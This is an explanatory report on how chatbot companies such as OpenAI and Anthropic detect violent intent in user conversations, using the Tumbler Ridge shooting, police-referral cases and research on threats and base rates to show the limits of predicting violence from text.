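# Detecting violent intent in chatbot logs: base rates and the limits of prediction

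## How chatbot companies look for violent users, and how accuracy is measured

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs that a user may be about to hurt someone. Software flags worrying conversations, employees read them, and the company can then close the account or report the user to the police. The companies are trying to predict violence from text. Psychologists, psychiatrists and criminologists have worked on predicting violence for about seventy years, with modest success, but not at this scale. A psychiatrist assesses one patient at a time, usually for a reason, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has more than a billion users, nearly all of whom will never attack anybody.

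Much of the public argument starts from Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, Canada. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the posts and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it. OpenAI's rule at the time required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company judged that the account did not meet that standard. It banned the account.

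On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at the family home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after learning of the attack. The Associated Press reported in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) that the police already knew of her from earlier contacts over her mental health.

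Sixteen days after the killings, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account to the police in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. Reviewers in June 2025 had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a case could qualify even if the user never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She dated the work on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, and so before the killings, but did not mention whether anyone had reviewed accounts closed under the old criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed this account, and the company found it only after Van Rootselaar's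 name was public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April in a letter to its local newspaper. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). Lawsuits and calls for a legal duty to report have followed. In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents on its policies and on the chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

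The software found the account, people read it, and some of them were worried. The problem came afterwards, when someone had to decide whether the worry justified a call to the police. That decision is hard to judge. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and "imminent" ordinarily means days or weeks, so there may have been no imminent threat to find in June 2025. The reviewers also saw this account as one alarming account among others, without knowing what the user would later do. Judging their decision fairly requires knowing how many equally alarming accounts came to nothing, and O'Leary gave no figure for that. A rule loose enough to cover this account would also cover the others that resemble it.

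### From flag to police report

The fullest description of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company published on 28 April, the week after Altman's apology appeared.

Detection begins with automated scanning, for which OpenAI lists several tools. Classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories or score it, for instance by how likely it is to break a rule. Reasoning models are language models that work through a question in intermediate steps before answering, which lets them take more context into account. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be forbidden, and blocklists do something similar for listed items. Both can catch only what somebody has already listed. Nobody can list intentions in advance, so detecting violent intent presumably depends mostly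 on classifiers and reasoning models. Scanning produces a flag, an automated signal that sends a conversation or an account for further review.

Trained employees then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. Their access is limited and goes through secure systems. OpenAI says it includes this step because software may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Software might, for example, flag people who intend no violence but ask ChatGPT about massacres in the news, write crime fiction with it, or tell it how angry they are with their relatives. Conversely, a message that looks harmless alone can be worrying as part of a longer series.

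A reviewer can dismiss the case or give it low priority, find that the user has broken the rules, or escalate it. The reviewer judges whether the text breaks OpenAI's policies and whether the user "may carry out an act of violence". A policy violation is enough for a ban. When OpenAI bans a user, it disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement ends there, including most bans for violence, and nobody outside the company hears of it.

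OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for "a limited subset" of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk using what the company calls structured criteria, which it did not list. If they conclude that the risk to others is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

That last step is a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police without a legal demand. Police can also demand data from OpenAI, which handles those cases separately. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. In those cases an investigator already had a suspicion, whereas a referral starts with the company's software flagging a user.

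OpenAI also uses gentler measures. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that it might pause the user's account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

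Each stage examines only the cases that the previous one passed on, so reviewers cannot catch a case that the software never flagged. The process also has no single accuracy, because flags, bans and referrals each have their own. A flag can be a poor predictor of violence even when a referral, which follows two further rounds of human reading, is a much better one.

### A billion users and two hundred referrals

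OpenAI reported "1.2B weekly users" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026. A month later, it disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. That is a little over two referrals a day, or roughly one per six million weekly users over the quarter. The ratio is approximate because more people use ChatGPT over a quarter than in any one week, and OpenAI did not state how many users the referrals concerned.

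OpenAI also makes few violence referrals compared with its other reports. It sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first six months of 2026. Detecting abusive images is a different kind of task, because the image is itself the offence and software can match known images by their digital fingerprints. A conversation about killing someone is usually neither an offence nor a plan.

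The 200 referrals provide very little information about accuracy. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out: the countries and agencies involved, how many cases concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, and how the total compares with earlier quarters. A low number could equally come from a careful process that reports only dangerous people or from one that misses most of them.

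OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories in support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

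The referral may well have saved a child's life, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Rijo does not report a court finding of guilt. If the man was detained continuously, his detention began around 20 June, so the referral that led to it came before the quarter OpenAI was counting. The larger problem is that two selected examples cannot show what happened in the other cases. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

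### The measures of accuracy

A detection system's accuracy can be measured in several ways, and much confusion comes from quoting one measure as though it were another. To illustrate the differences, suppose that a company scans 1,000 users and that someone can follow all of them for a year and learn which ones commit a serious act of violence.

| | Commits violence within the year | Does not | Total |
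|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of a given population that will do what is being predicted within a given time. In this example it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The real rate among chatbot users is far lower, but 10% keeps the numbers easy to read.

**Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags. Of the 100 people who go on to commit violence, the system flags 80 and misses 20, so its sensitivity is 80%.

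**Specificity** is the share of harmless people whom the system does not flag, which here is 810 out of 900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people it does flag, the remaining 10%.

**Positive predictive value**, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who are true cases. The system flags 170 people and 80 of them turn violent, so the PPV is 47%. This is the relevant number for a flagged person and for the police officer deciding how to respond.

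The false positive rate and the PPV are easy to mix up. The false positive rate in this example is 10%, meaning that 10% of the harmless users were flagged. The share of flags that are wrong is much higher, at 53% (90 of 170), which makes the PPV 47%. The table has nine harmless users for every violent one, so flagging even a small fraction of the harmless group produces many false alarms.

Classifiers and risk scales usually produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold flags more true cases but also more harmless people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Researchers therefore like to use a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The most common is the **AUC** ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of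 1 means that every true case scores higher than every non-case.

The AUC can be calculated from the table by giving flagged users a score of one and unflagged users a score of zero. Pairing each of the 100 violent users with each of the 900 harmless ones gives 90,000 pairs. The violent user has the higher score in 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them. Another 23,400 pairs are ties, which by convention count as half. The AUC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85.

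An AUC of 0.85 would be good for almost any prediction of human behaviour. But AUC does not depend on the base rate, so the people flagged by a classifier with that score could be mostly dangerous or nearly all harmless. A company that reports only its classifier's AUC has not disclosed how often its flags are right.

A company can usually fill in only the row totals of such a table for a real chatbot, because it knows whom it flagged but rarely learns what its users went on to do. Someone also has to decide what counts as a flag, what counts as violence, and how long to wait for it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, these choices change how Van Rootselaar is classified. If the automated scan counts as the flag, she belongs among the 80 true cases that the system flagged. If the decision to refer counts as the flag, she belongs among the 20 misses. If the waiting period is six months from the ban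 instead of a year, she counts as someone who did not commit violence.

### The argument against acting on flags

These measures make it possible to state with some precision a common objection to reporting users to the police. It has four premises:

1. Serious violence is very rare among chatbot users.
2. The accuracy that anyone can attain in predicting it is limited.
3. So most of the people whom such a system flags are harmless.
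4. Severe action against people who are mostly harmless is unjustified.

If all four claims hold, companies should not take severe action based on a flag. The first two are factual, and evidence can settle them at least roughly. The third follows from them by arithmetic, but only if violence is rare enough and prediction poor enough. It could also hold for the automated flags but not for the 200 or so cases that reach the police.

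The fourth is a moral claim, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it. Firefighters go to every alarm, even though most are false, because an unnecessary visit does little harm and a missed fire can kill people. Whether a police referral is comparable depends on how the police respond, which can range from a conversation on the doorstep to 54 days in custody.

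## Violent words, violent intent and later violence

The companies' software processes only text, but people who argue against acting on its flags treat the companies as predictors of violence. A company that claims its system "detects violence" could mean that the system detects violent words, detects violent intent or predicts later violence, and each claim needs its own check.

It might mean that the system finds **violent content**, that is, passages that threaten, plan or dwell on hurting someone. The company checks this by having trained readers label the same passages and comparing their labels with the software's. The readers will disagree about some passages, but the check requires only the text.

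Saying that a system detects violent intent might mean that it finds people with a **present intention** to harm someone. Nobody else can observe the writer's state of mind at the time of writing. Investigators infer it from other things the person has done, such as buying a gun or following someone home, and they may never be sure. Intentions can also be half-formed or conditional ("if she turns up with him"), and people can abandon them.

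It might also mean that the system finds people who will commit a **later violent act**. Checking this requires following the writers for a stated period and recording who commits a violent act. A score that predicts such acts well has predictive validity.

Software can identify violent messages accurately and still predict violent acts poorly. Suppose software flags 1,000 messages as threats to kill, and careful readers agree with every flag. If ten of the writers go on to attack someone, the positive predictive value is 100% for threats and 1% for attacks. Reading the text more accurately would not raise the 1%, because the other 990 messages are also threats.

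Some of those 990 writers may have meant what they wrote. Someone can sincerely plan to attack a colleague and then sober up, or let a friend talk him out of it, so that he had violent intent but committed no violence. Intentions also arise late. A man who starts a fatal fight outside a bar next month has no plan to detect today.

OpenAI's reviewers have to judge whether a user has broken the rules and whether he will attack someone. They can settle the first question by reading the chat, but the second depends on facts that are mostly not in it.

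### Hard cases

The differences are easiest to see with writers whose words and intentions come apart.

| Writer | Violent content? | Intention to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist drafting a massacre | Yes | No |
| An employee venting about a manager | Yes | Usually not, or only for a few minutes |
| A person making a joke | Yes | No |
| A person using the chatbot as a diary | Yes | Anything from none to a settled plan |
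| A frightened woman repeating her husband's threats | Yes | Yes, but the intention is his |
| A new mother with unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby | Yes | No |
| A planner who asks about a building's entrances and opening hours | No | Yes |

A perfect detector of violent content would flag every writer in the table except the planner, the only one who certainly intends harm.

Context helps a reviewer identify some harmless messages about violence. A novelist's chat history, for example, probably contains chapter outlines and discussion of the dialogue. But anyone can tell a chatbot that he is writing a novel, so the claim alone is not enough. Jokes are harder to identify because a joke and a threat may differ only in what the writer meant. Asking the writer afterwards doesn't help much, since many people who were serious will also tell the police that they were joking.

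Reviewers see a lot of diary-like writing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a woman who used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living" and a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

The frightened wife has described a real danger, and violence may well follow, but she will not commit it. The company would send the police after the wrong person if it reported her as a violent user, but it would ignore a credible threat against her if it dismissed the conversation because she is harmless.

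Psychologists call the new mother's thoughts intrusive because they are unwanted and horrify the person who has them. Fairbrother and colleagues (2022), in *Postpartum Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, asked women in British Columbia about such thoughts and their behaviour towards their babies. About 44% reported unwanted thoughts of harming the baby on purpose. Of these women, 2.6% reported some physical aggression towards the baby, compared with 3.1% of the women without such thoughts. Mothers may under-report aggression, but the study found no sign that the thoughts make violence more likely. A detector that treated descriptions of these thoughts as a warning of violence would be detecting distress instead.

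Someone planning violence may ask only questions about a building that an electrician or a parent could also ask. OpenAI's looser referral criteria give reviewers more room to act when a planner's messages are vague, but also when someone is keeping a diary or venting.

### Two Claude users reported to the police

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026.

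On a Friday in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The following Tuesday, Anthropic told the San Francisco police that the man intended to kill its employees. It also banned his account. These details come from Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), a commentary that draws on the San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." The man told the Standard that he had been joking. When the Standard published its article on 4 September, police had neither arrested nor charged him.

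The other case began at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's", meaning the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At 1:07 the next morning she wrote that this was the "100% last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes both messages.

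According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and they were severe enough to go to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation (Tech Times UK, *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*, 2026). Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Sheriff Carmine Marceno later said that she used AI like a "diary". Court records show a felony charge, dated 30 September, for threatening in writing to commit a mass shooting or a terrorist attack, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The court assigned her a public defender and scheduled the arraignment for 2 November (Constantin, *'You are never truly anonymous'*, 2026).

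Were these true positives? As detections of violent content, yes. Nobody who labels either conversation as a threat has misread it.

It is unclear whether either person intended violence. If the man in San Francisco had not bought a rifle, he made up at least one part of his message, which would fit with a joke. If he had bought one, that would prove little by itself, since millions of Americans own rifles. It would be stronger evidence of intent if he had looked up Amodei's home address or travelled to Anthropic's offices. The same reasoning applies to the woman's new gun and to anything she did near the sheriff's office.

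Their explanations also differ. The man denied being sincere, while the woman, if the sheriff's account is right, said she did not think she was threatening anybody because she did not think anybody was reading. Her explanation makes it less likely that she wanted to frighten the deputies. It is little evidence of whether she wanted to shoot them, since people are often more honest when they write something they expect nobody else to read, such as a diary.

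Neither case can show whether the person would have become violent. The Standard's article appeared only weeks after the man's message, far too soon to rule out a later attack. In Florida, the record would show no shooting whether the arrest prevented one or the woman would never have carried one out.

A court could convict her without finding that she would have opened fire, because the Florida statute punishes the threat itself. The statute covers writing sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", and the court may have to decide whether a chat with software qualifies. A conviction would be a finding about violent content and how she transmitted it.

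Anthropic's standard for reporting is unclear. Its policy on government requests makes an exception for emergencies that may involve imminent physical harm or death, while its privacy policy allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm". Four days between a message and a call to the police is slow for an emergency, although the public doesn't know when the software flagged the message or when somebody first read it. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet, and he notes that days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

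Two other reports describe a case in which police checked a threat against outside evidence. On 24 November a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, grew frustrated with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the South Korean police. Eight days after the message, officers went to his home while a tactical unit stood by. They found no hazardous materials and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). It appeared to the police that he had been joking. Because officers checked, this is about as close to a demonstrated false positive for intention as such a case can come. According to 林 and 杨's *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (2026), South Korean police were still studying whether a threat typed to an AI, rather than posted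 in public, met the standard for punishment.

In a contrasting case, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, police who checked on her found that she had ended the relationship by phone because she was worried about his reaction. He had since pestered her with calls and messages, some from numbers he generated with apps, and she had kept screenshots of the threatening ones. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, under a deal that gave him eight years of probation and no prison term.

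OpenAI flagged a man who was already harming someone, though the woman's screenshots were much better evidence of that than the chat. It remains uncertain whether he would have killed her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said that he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

These cases don't show how often such referrals are right, because journalists mostly hear about the ones that lead to a police visit. Anthropic's published figures don't show it either, because its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative. Tom's Hardware noted this omission in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

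### How often thoughts and threats lead to violence

Researchers have studied violent thoughts and threats outside chatbots for decades. The share of people who go on to commit violence varies widely with who they are and whom they told.

Thoughts of killing are common. In two studies reported in *Homicidal Fantasies*, Kenrick and Sheets (1993) asked a total of 760 American university students whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone. About three quarters of the men and three fifths of the women said they had. Such self-reports are imprecise, but even if the true share were half as large, homicidal fantasies would be far too common to identify a future killer. Some people who once kept such thoughts to themselves presumably now type them into a chatbot.

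Threats are a more serious sign, at least when they lead to a conviction. Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2008), in *Threats to Kill*, followed 613 people convicted in Victoria, Australia, of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44% were later convicted of violence, 19 (3%) had committed homicide, and another 16 had killed themselves.

These rates are high, and they are evidence against the idea that people who make threats never act on them. They also show that how well a conviction for threatening to kill predicts violence depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Within ten years, 44% of those convicted had gone on to commit a violent offence of some kind, but at most 3% had killed the person they threatened, since some of the 19 who killed may have killed somebody else.

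The Australian figures probably overstate the danger from a threatening chatbot user. The police and the courts had selected these people from a much larger number who said similar things, and many had other risk factors, such as drug problems. Their later violence may have been almost as predictable from their histories without the threat. The figures also cover ten years, a very long period when a company is trying to decide whether harm is imminent. But convictions miss violence that nobody reports, so the true rate of reoffending was presumably higher than 44%.

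Studies of schoolchildren give much lower rates. For *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, Cornell and colleagues (2004) trained staff at 35 schools in Virginia to investigate threats by pupils. The staff classified a threat as transient if it was a joke or a burst of anger that the pupil could resolve by explaining or apologising, and as substantive if the pupil's intent seemed to persist. Over a school year they handled 188 threats and judged about 70% of them transient. When the researchers followed up with principals, they learned of no threat that a pupil had carried out.

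This doesn't prove that the threats were empty, because the staff had intervened in the serious ones. Nekvasil and Cornell (2012) avoided part of this problem in *Student Reports of Peer Threats of Violence* by asking the targets. Of 3,756 high school students, about 12% said that someone at school had threatened them in the past 30 days. About a quarter of them had reported the threat, so most of the threats were made without any adult stepping in. Yet only about 9% of the threatened students said that the other student had carried out the threat. Many of the threats were to hit someone, so the share carried out is probably far lower for threats to kill.

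Investigators can improve on treating all threats alike by judging how serious each one is. A later study by Cornell and colleagues, *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice* (2018), compared school teams' judgements in 1,865 threat cases at 785 Virginia schools with what the pupils then did. The odds that a pupil would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high when the team had classified it as serious. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 5 to 30. Teams also watch a pupil more closely when they are worried about him, so they notice more attempts. But these teams could interview the pupil and talk to his teachers, which a reviewer reading a chat log cannot do.

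These rates may not hold for chatbot users. In the Australian and school studies, people mostly threatened someone they knew, and often wanted that person to hear it. A user who tells a chatbot that he will kill his manager may not want anyone else to know. That could mean he is more like the students with private fantasies, or that he is hiding a plan.

### Making a threat and posing one

People who protect politicians have long faced a version of this problem, since public figures receive many threats and few attacks. Threat assessment, which grew largely out of their work, means investigating case by case whether a person who has caused concern is moving towards an attack.

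The central distinction is between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by saying he will hurt someone, and poses a threat if he is preparing to do it. In *Assassination in the United States*, Fein and Vossekuil (1999), who worked on the subject with the US Secret Service, examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police beforehand.

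A plausible reason is that a person planning to shoot a politician has good reason to keep quiet, while someone who wants to frighten him has to let him know. Investigators who concentrated on threatening letters would therefore spend most of their time on people who wanted to frighten rather than attack. Fein and Vossekuil recommended looking at behaviour instead: whether the person has developed an interest in a target, acquired a weapon, or visited places where the target will be.

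A chatbot user may reveal that he bought a weapon or ask about a target's schedule. These details deserve more weight than how violent his language is, but the company sees them only if he types them, and it usually cannot check whether they are true.

### Leakage

Attackers who do not warn their targets often tell someone else. Researchers use the term "leakage" for a person's disclosure, to others or in writing, of an intention to attack. The argument for scanning chatbot conversations relies heavily on leakage, because a confession to ChatGPT looks like leakage that a company could detect.

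The usual evidence comes from two American studies. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002), produced for the Secret Service and the Department of Education, covers 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning something. Only 17% of the 41 attackers had threatened their targets directly. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), produced for the FBI, covers 63 people who had shot, or tried to shoot, people in a public or populated place. Of these, 56% had leaked an intention to commit violence.

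Both studies began with attackers and looked back, so they estimate the share of attackers who leaked. They do not show how likely a person who leaks is to attack, which is what a police officer who receives a referral needs to know. That likelihood also depends on how many harmless people say the same sort of thing, and neither study counted them.

Most attackers may tell someone in advance even if very few of the people who say such things go on to attack. Suppose that ten of one million teenagers will attack a school, and that eight of the ten tell someone beforehand, in line with the Secret Service's 81%. Suppose also that 2% of the other teenagers, about 20,000, at some point say something that sounds just the same, because they are angry or want attention. Then 80% of the attackers made such a statement, but only 8 of the roughly 20,008 teenagers who made one attacked, or about one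 in 2,500.

Leakage is still informative, because in this example the teenagers who made such a remark were almost 200 times as likely to attack as those who did not (8 in 20,008 against 2 in 979,992). A teacher who hears the remark has good reason to ask questions, even though the pupil will almost certainly never attack anyone.

Looking back also tends to inflate the share of attackers who leaked their intent. After a shooting, investigators interview friends and read old messages, and a remark that everyone had ignored now looks like a warning. They don't search the messages of harmless teenagers as carefully. To avoid this bias, researchers have to start with the remarks and track what the speakers do later, as Warren and colleagues did with people convicted of threats.

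It also matters who hears the remark. In the school attacks, the people who knew something in advance were nearly always the attacker's friends, schoolmates or siblings. They knew how he normally talked, and some could have found out whether he had a gun. The reviewer of a chat log has to judge a stranger using only what that person chose to type.

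## How rare violence is among chatbot users

How much a threatening message should worry a reviewer depends partly on how common attacks are. The base rate can range from about one in nine to one in several hundred million, depending on what someone counts, so the statement that serious violence is "very rare" is too vague to help the reviewer.

### Four choices behind every base rate

A base rate needs an outcome, a population, a time window and a unit. For example, in *Association of prior criminal charges and convictions*, Schleimer, Ross and Rowhani-Rahbar (2025) used Washington State court records to track about 1.28 million adults who had received an infraction, such as a speeding or littering ticket, between 2015 and 2019. This group, which they used to approximate the general population, received new violent charges at a rate of 1.28 per 1,000 person-years, or about one adult in 780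 each year. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

This rate depends heavily on the outcome, population and time window, even when each is changed on its own. Counting only public mass attacks, instead of any violent charge, lowers it to something like one in seven million. Counting only people already charged with a violent misdemeanour (a less serious crime) raises it to about one in nine. Shortening the window from a year to a week lowers it to one in 41,000.

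The base rate also depends on whether a company counts users, conversations or messages, which is easy to overlook. In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and, according to Gizmodo, handled about 18 billion messages a week. That is about 22 messages per user per week, or nearly 1,200 a year. Suppose that everyone who will face a violent charge this year writes exactly one message that reveals their intent. The company would then be looking for one user in 780, but one message in about 900,000. The rate per conversation would fall somewhere in between. An error rate per message therefore can't be compared directly with a base rate per user, even if both appear as small percentages in the same document.

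### Base rates for the general population

These are approximate American rates for four outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | In a year | In a month | In a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violent charge | 1.28 per 1,000 person-years | 1 in 780 | 1 in 9,400 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Charge for a violent crime as the FBI defines it | 0.32 per 1,000 person-years | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
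| Homicide | 22,829 deaths ÷ 335 million residents | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 760,000 |
| Public mass attack | 50 attackers (assumed) ÷ 335 million residents | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 350 million |

The first two rows use the Washington group with infractions. The FBI's definition of violent crime covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, so it leaves out most pushes and punches. The homicide row uses the national count for 2023, which Schleimer and colleagues cite. That count is of victims, but most homicides have one victim and one killer, so the number of killers should be similar.

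The figure of 50 mass attackers a year is an assumption, not an official count. Any count depends on how many victims an attack must have and on whether shootings within families or between gangs qualify. A broader definition that included 500 attackers would give a rate of one in 670,000 a year, which is still very rare.

Charges are an imperfect measure of assault. Many victims never call the police, and many calls never lead to a charge, so the share of adults who assault someone in a year is certainly higher than one in 780. Ten times that rate would be one in 78. A charge also doesn't prove that the person did it. The same Washington group had only 0.43 violent convictions per 1,000 person-years, a third of the rate for charges. For crimes under the FBI's definition, the conviction rate was 0.05 per 1,000, or one in 20,000 a year. The rate of violence in this group therefore ranges from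 one in 780 to one in 20,000 a year, depending on which crimes count as violent and whether the measure is charges or convictions.

A rare outcome can still happen often in a large enough population. At American rates, OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would commit about 82,000 homicides and 180 public mass attacks a year. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or 800 a year. Even if every referral concerned a future killer, they would cover about 1% of the homicides. Many of the other homicides would be unplanned and leave no trace in a chat.

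### Whether chatbot users resemble everyone else

Applying these rates to chatbot users assumes that the users are about as violent as the general population. This has become more reasonable as chatbots have spread, because the larger the share of the population that uses a product, the less its users can differ from the population as a whole. By mid-2025, roughly 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT every week, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The number of weekly users has since risen by about 70%.

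There are still reasons to think the true rate is lower. Men commit most violence, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names now account for over half of consumer use. The Washington group with infractions was 63% male, so its rate is probably a bit high for ChatGPT's users. People without a phone or a steady internet connection are also largely missing from the user figures, and some of them live in places where violence is common.

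There are also reasons to expect a higher rate among chatbot users. The homicide rate is calculated across all residents, including small children and the very old, who almost never kill anyone and rarely use chatbots. Lonely or angry people may be especially drawn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. Someone planning an attack also has practical reasons to use one.

Accounting for where users live could raise or lower the estimated rate of violence. OpenAI found that over half of its active adult users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Homicide is much more common in Mexico and Brazil than in the United States, and much rarer in Spain and Portugal. An American rate is therefore a poor guide to users in Brazil or Portugal, even if it is about right for the average user.

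If chatbot users were three times as likely to kill as Americans in general, their base rate would be one in 5,000 a year instead of one in 15,000. A criminologist would consider that a large difference, but 4,999 of every 5,000 users would still kill nobody in a given year. The base rate depends far more on which outcome is counted, and over what period, than on how chatbot users differ from the general population.

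Companies also count accounts rather than people. Van Rootselaar had two ChatGPT accounts, and families sometimes share one. A rate per account will therefore differ from a rate per person, and outsiders can't work out by how much.

### Conditional base rates

A reviewer usually knows something about a user besides the fact that he uses ChatGPT. A conditional base rate is the base rate among people who share a known trait, such as a criminal record. This group is called a reference class.

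Schleimer and colleagues compared the people with infractions to people who had faced various misdemeanour charges. The rates below are new charges per 1,000 person-years.

| First charge in the study period | Any new violent charge | New violent charge, FBI definition |
|---|---|---|
| Infraction only | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Drug or alcohol misdemeanour | 23.35 | 5.25 |
| Firearm misdemeanour | 41.96 | 14.61 |
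| Violent misdemeanour | 116.79 | 15.85 |
| Domestic violence misdemeanour | 132.48 | 16.05 |

Within five years, 30.8% of people with a violent misdemeanour charge had another violent charge. They received new violent charges about 90 times as often as people with infractions. The public's rate, a one in 780 chance of a violent charge this year, is therefore far too low an estimate for someone in this group.

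Which group looks most dangerous depends on the outcome measured. The firearm offences in the study were nearly all non-violent, such as unlawful possession. People charged with them faced new violent charges only about a third as often as people charged with violence. But for the serious crimes in the FBI's definition, the two groups had almost the same rate. For someone worried about a shooting, a firearm charge therefore matters more than it appears to in the "any violence" column.

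Even in high-risk groups, most people do not commit serious violence in a given year. Among people with a violent misdemeanour charge, about one in 63 was charged in a given year with a violent crime as the FBI defines it.

The 90-fold difference probably overstates the difference in behaviour. Police already know the people in the higher-risk group, and a partner who has called the police once may be more willing to call again, so more of that group's later violence ends in a charge.

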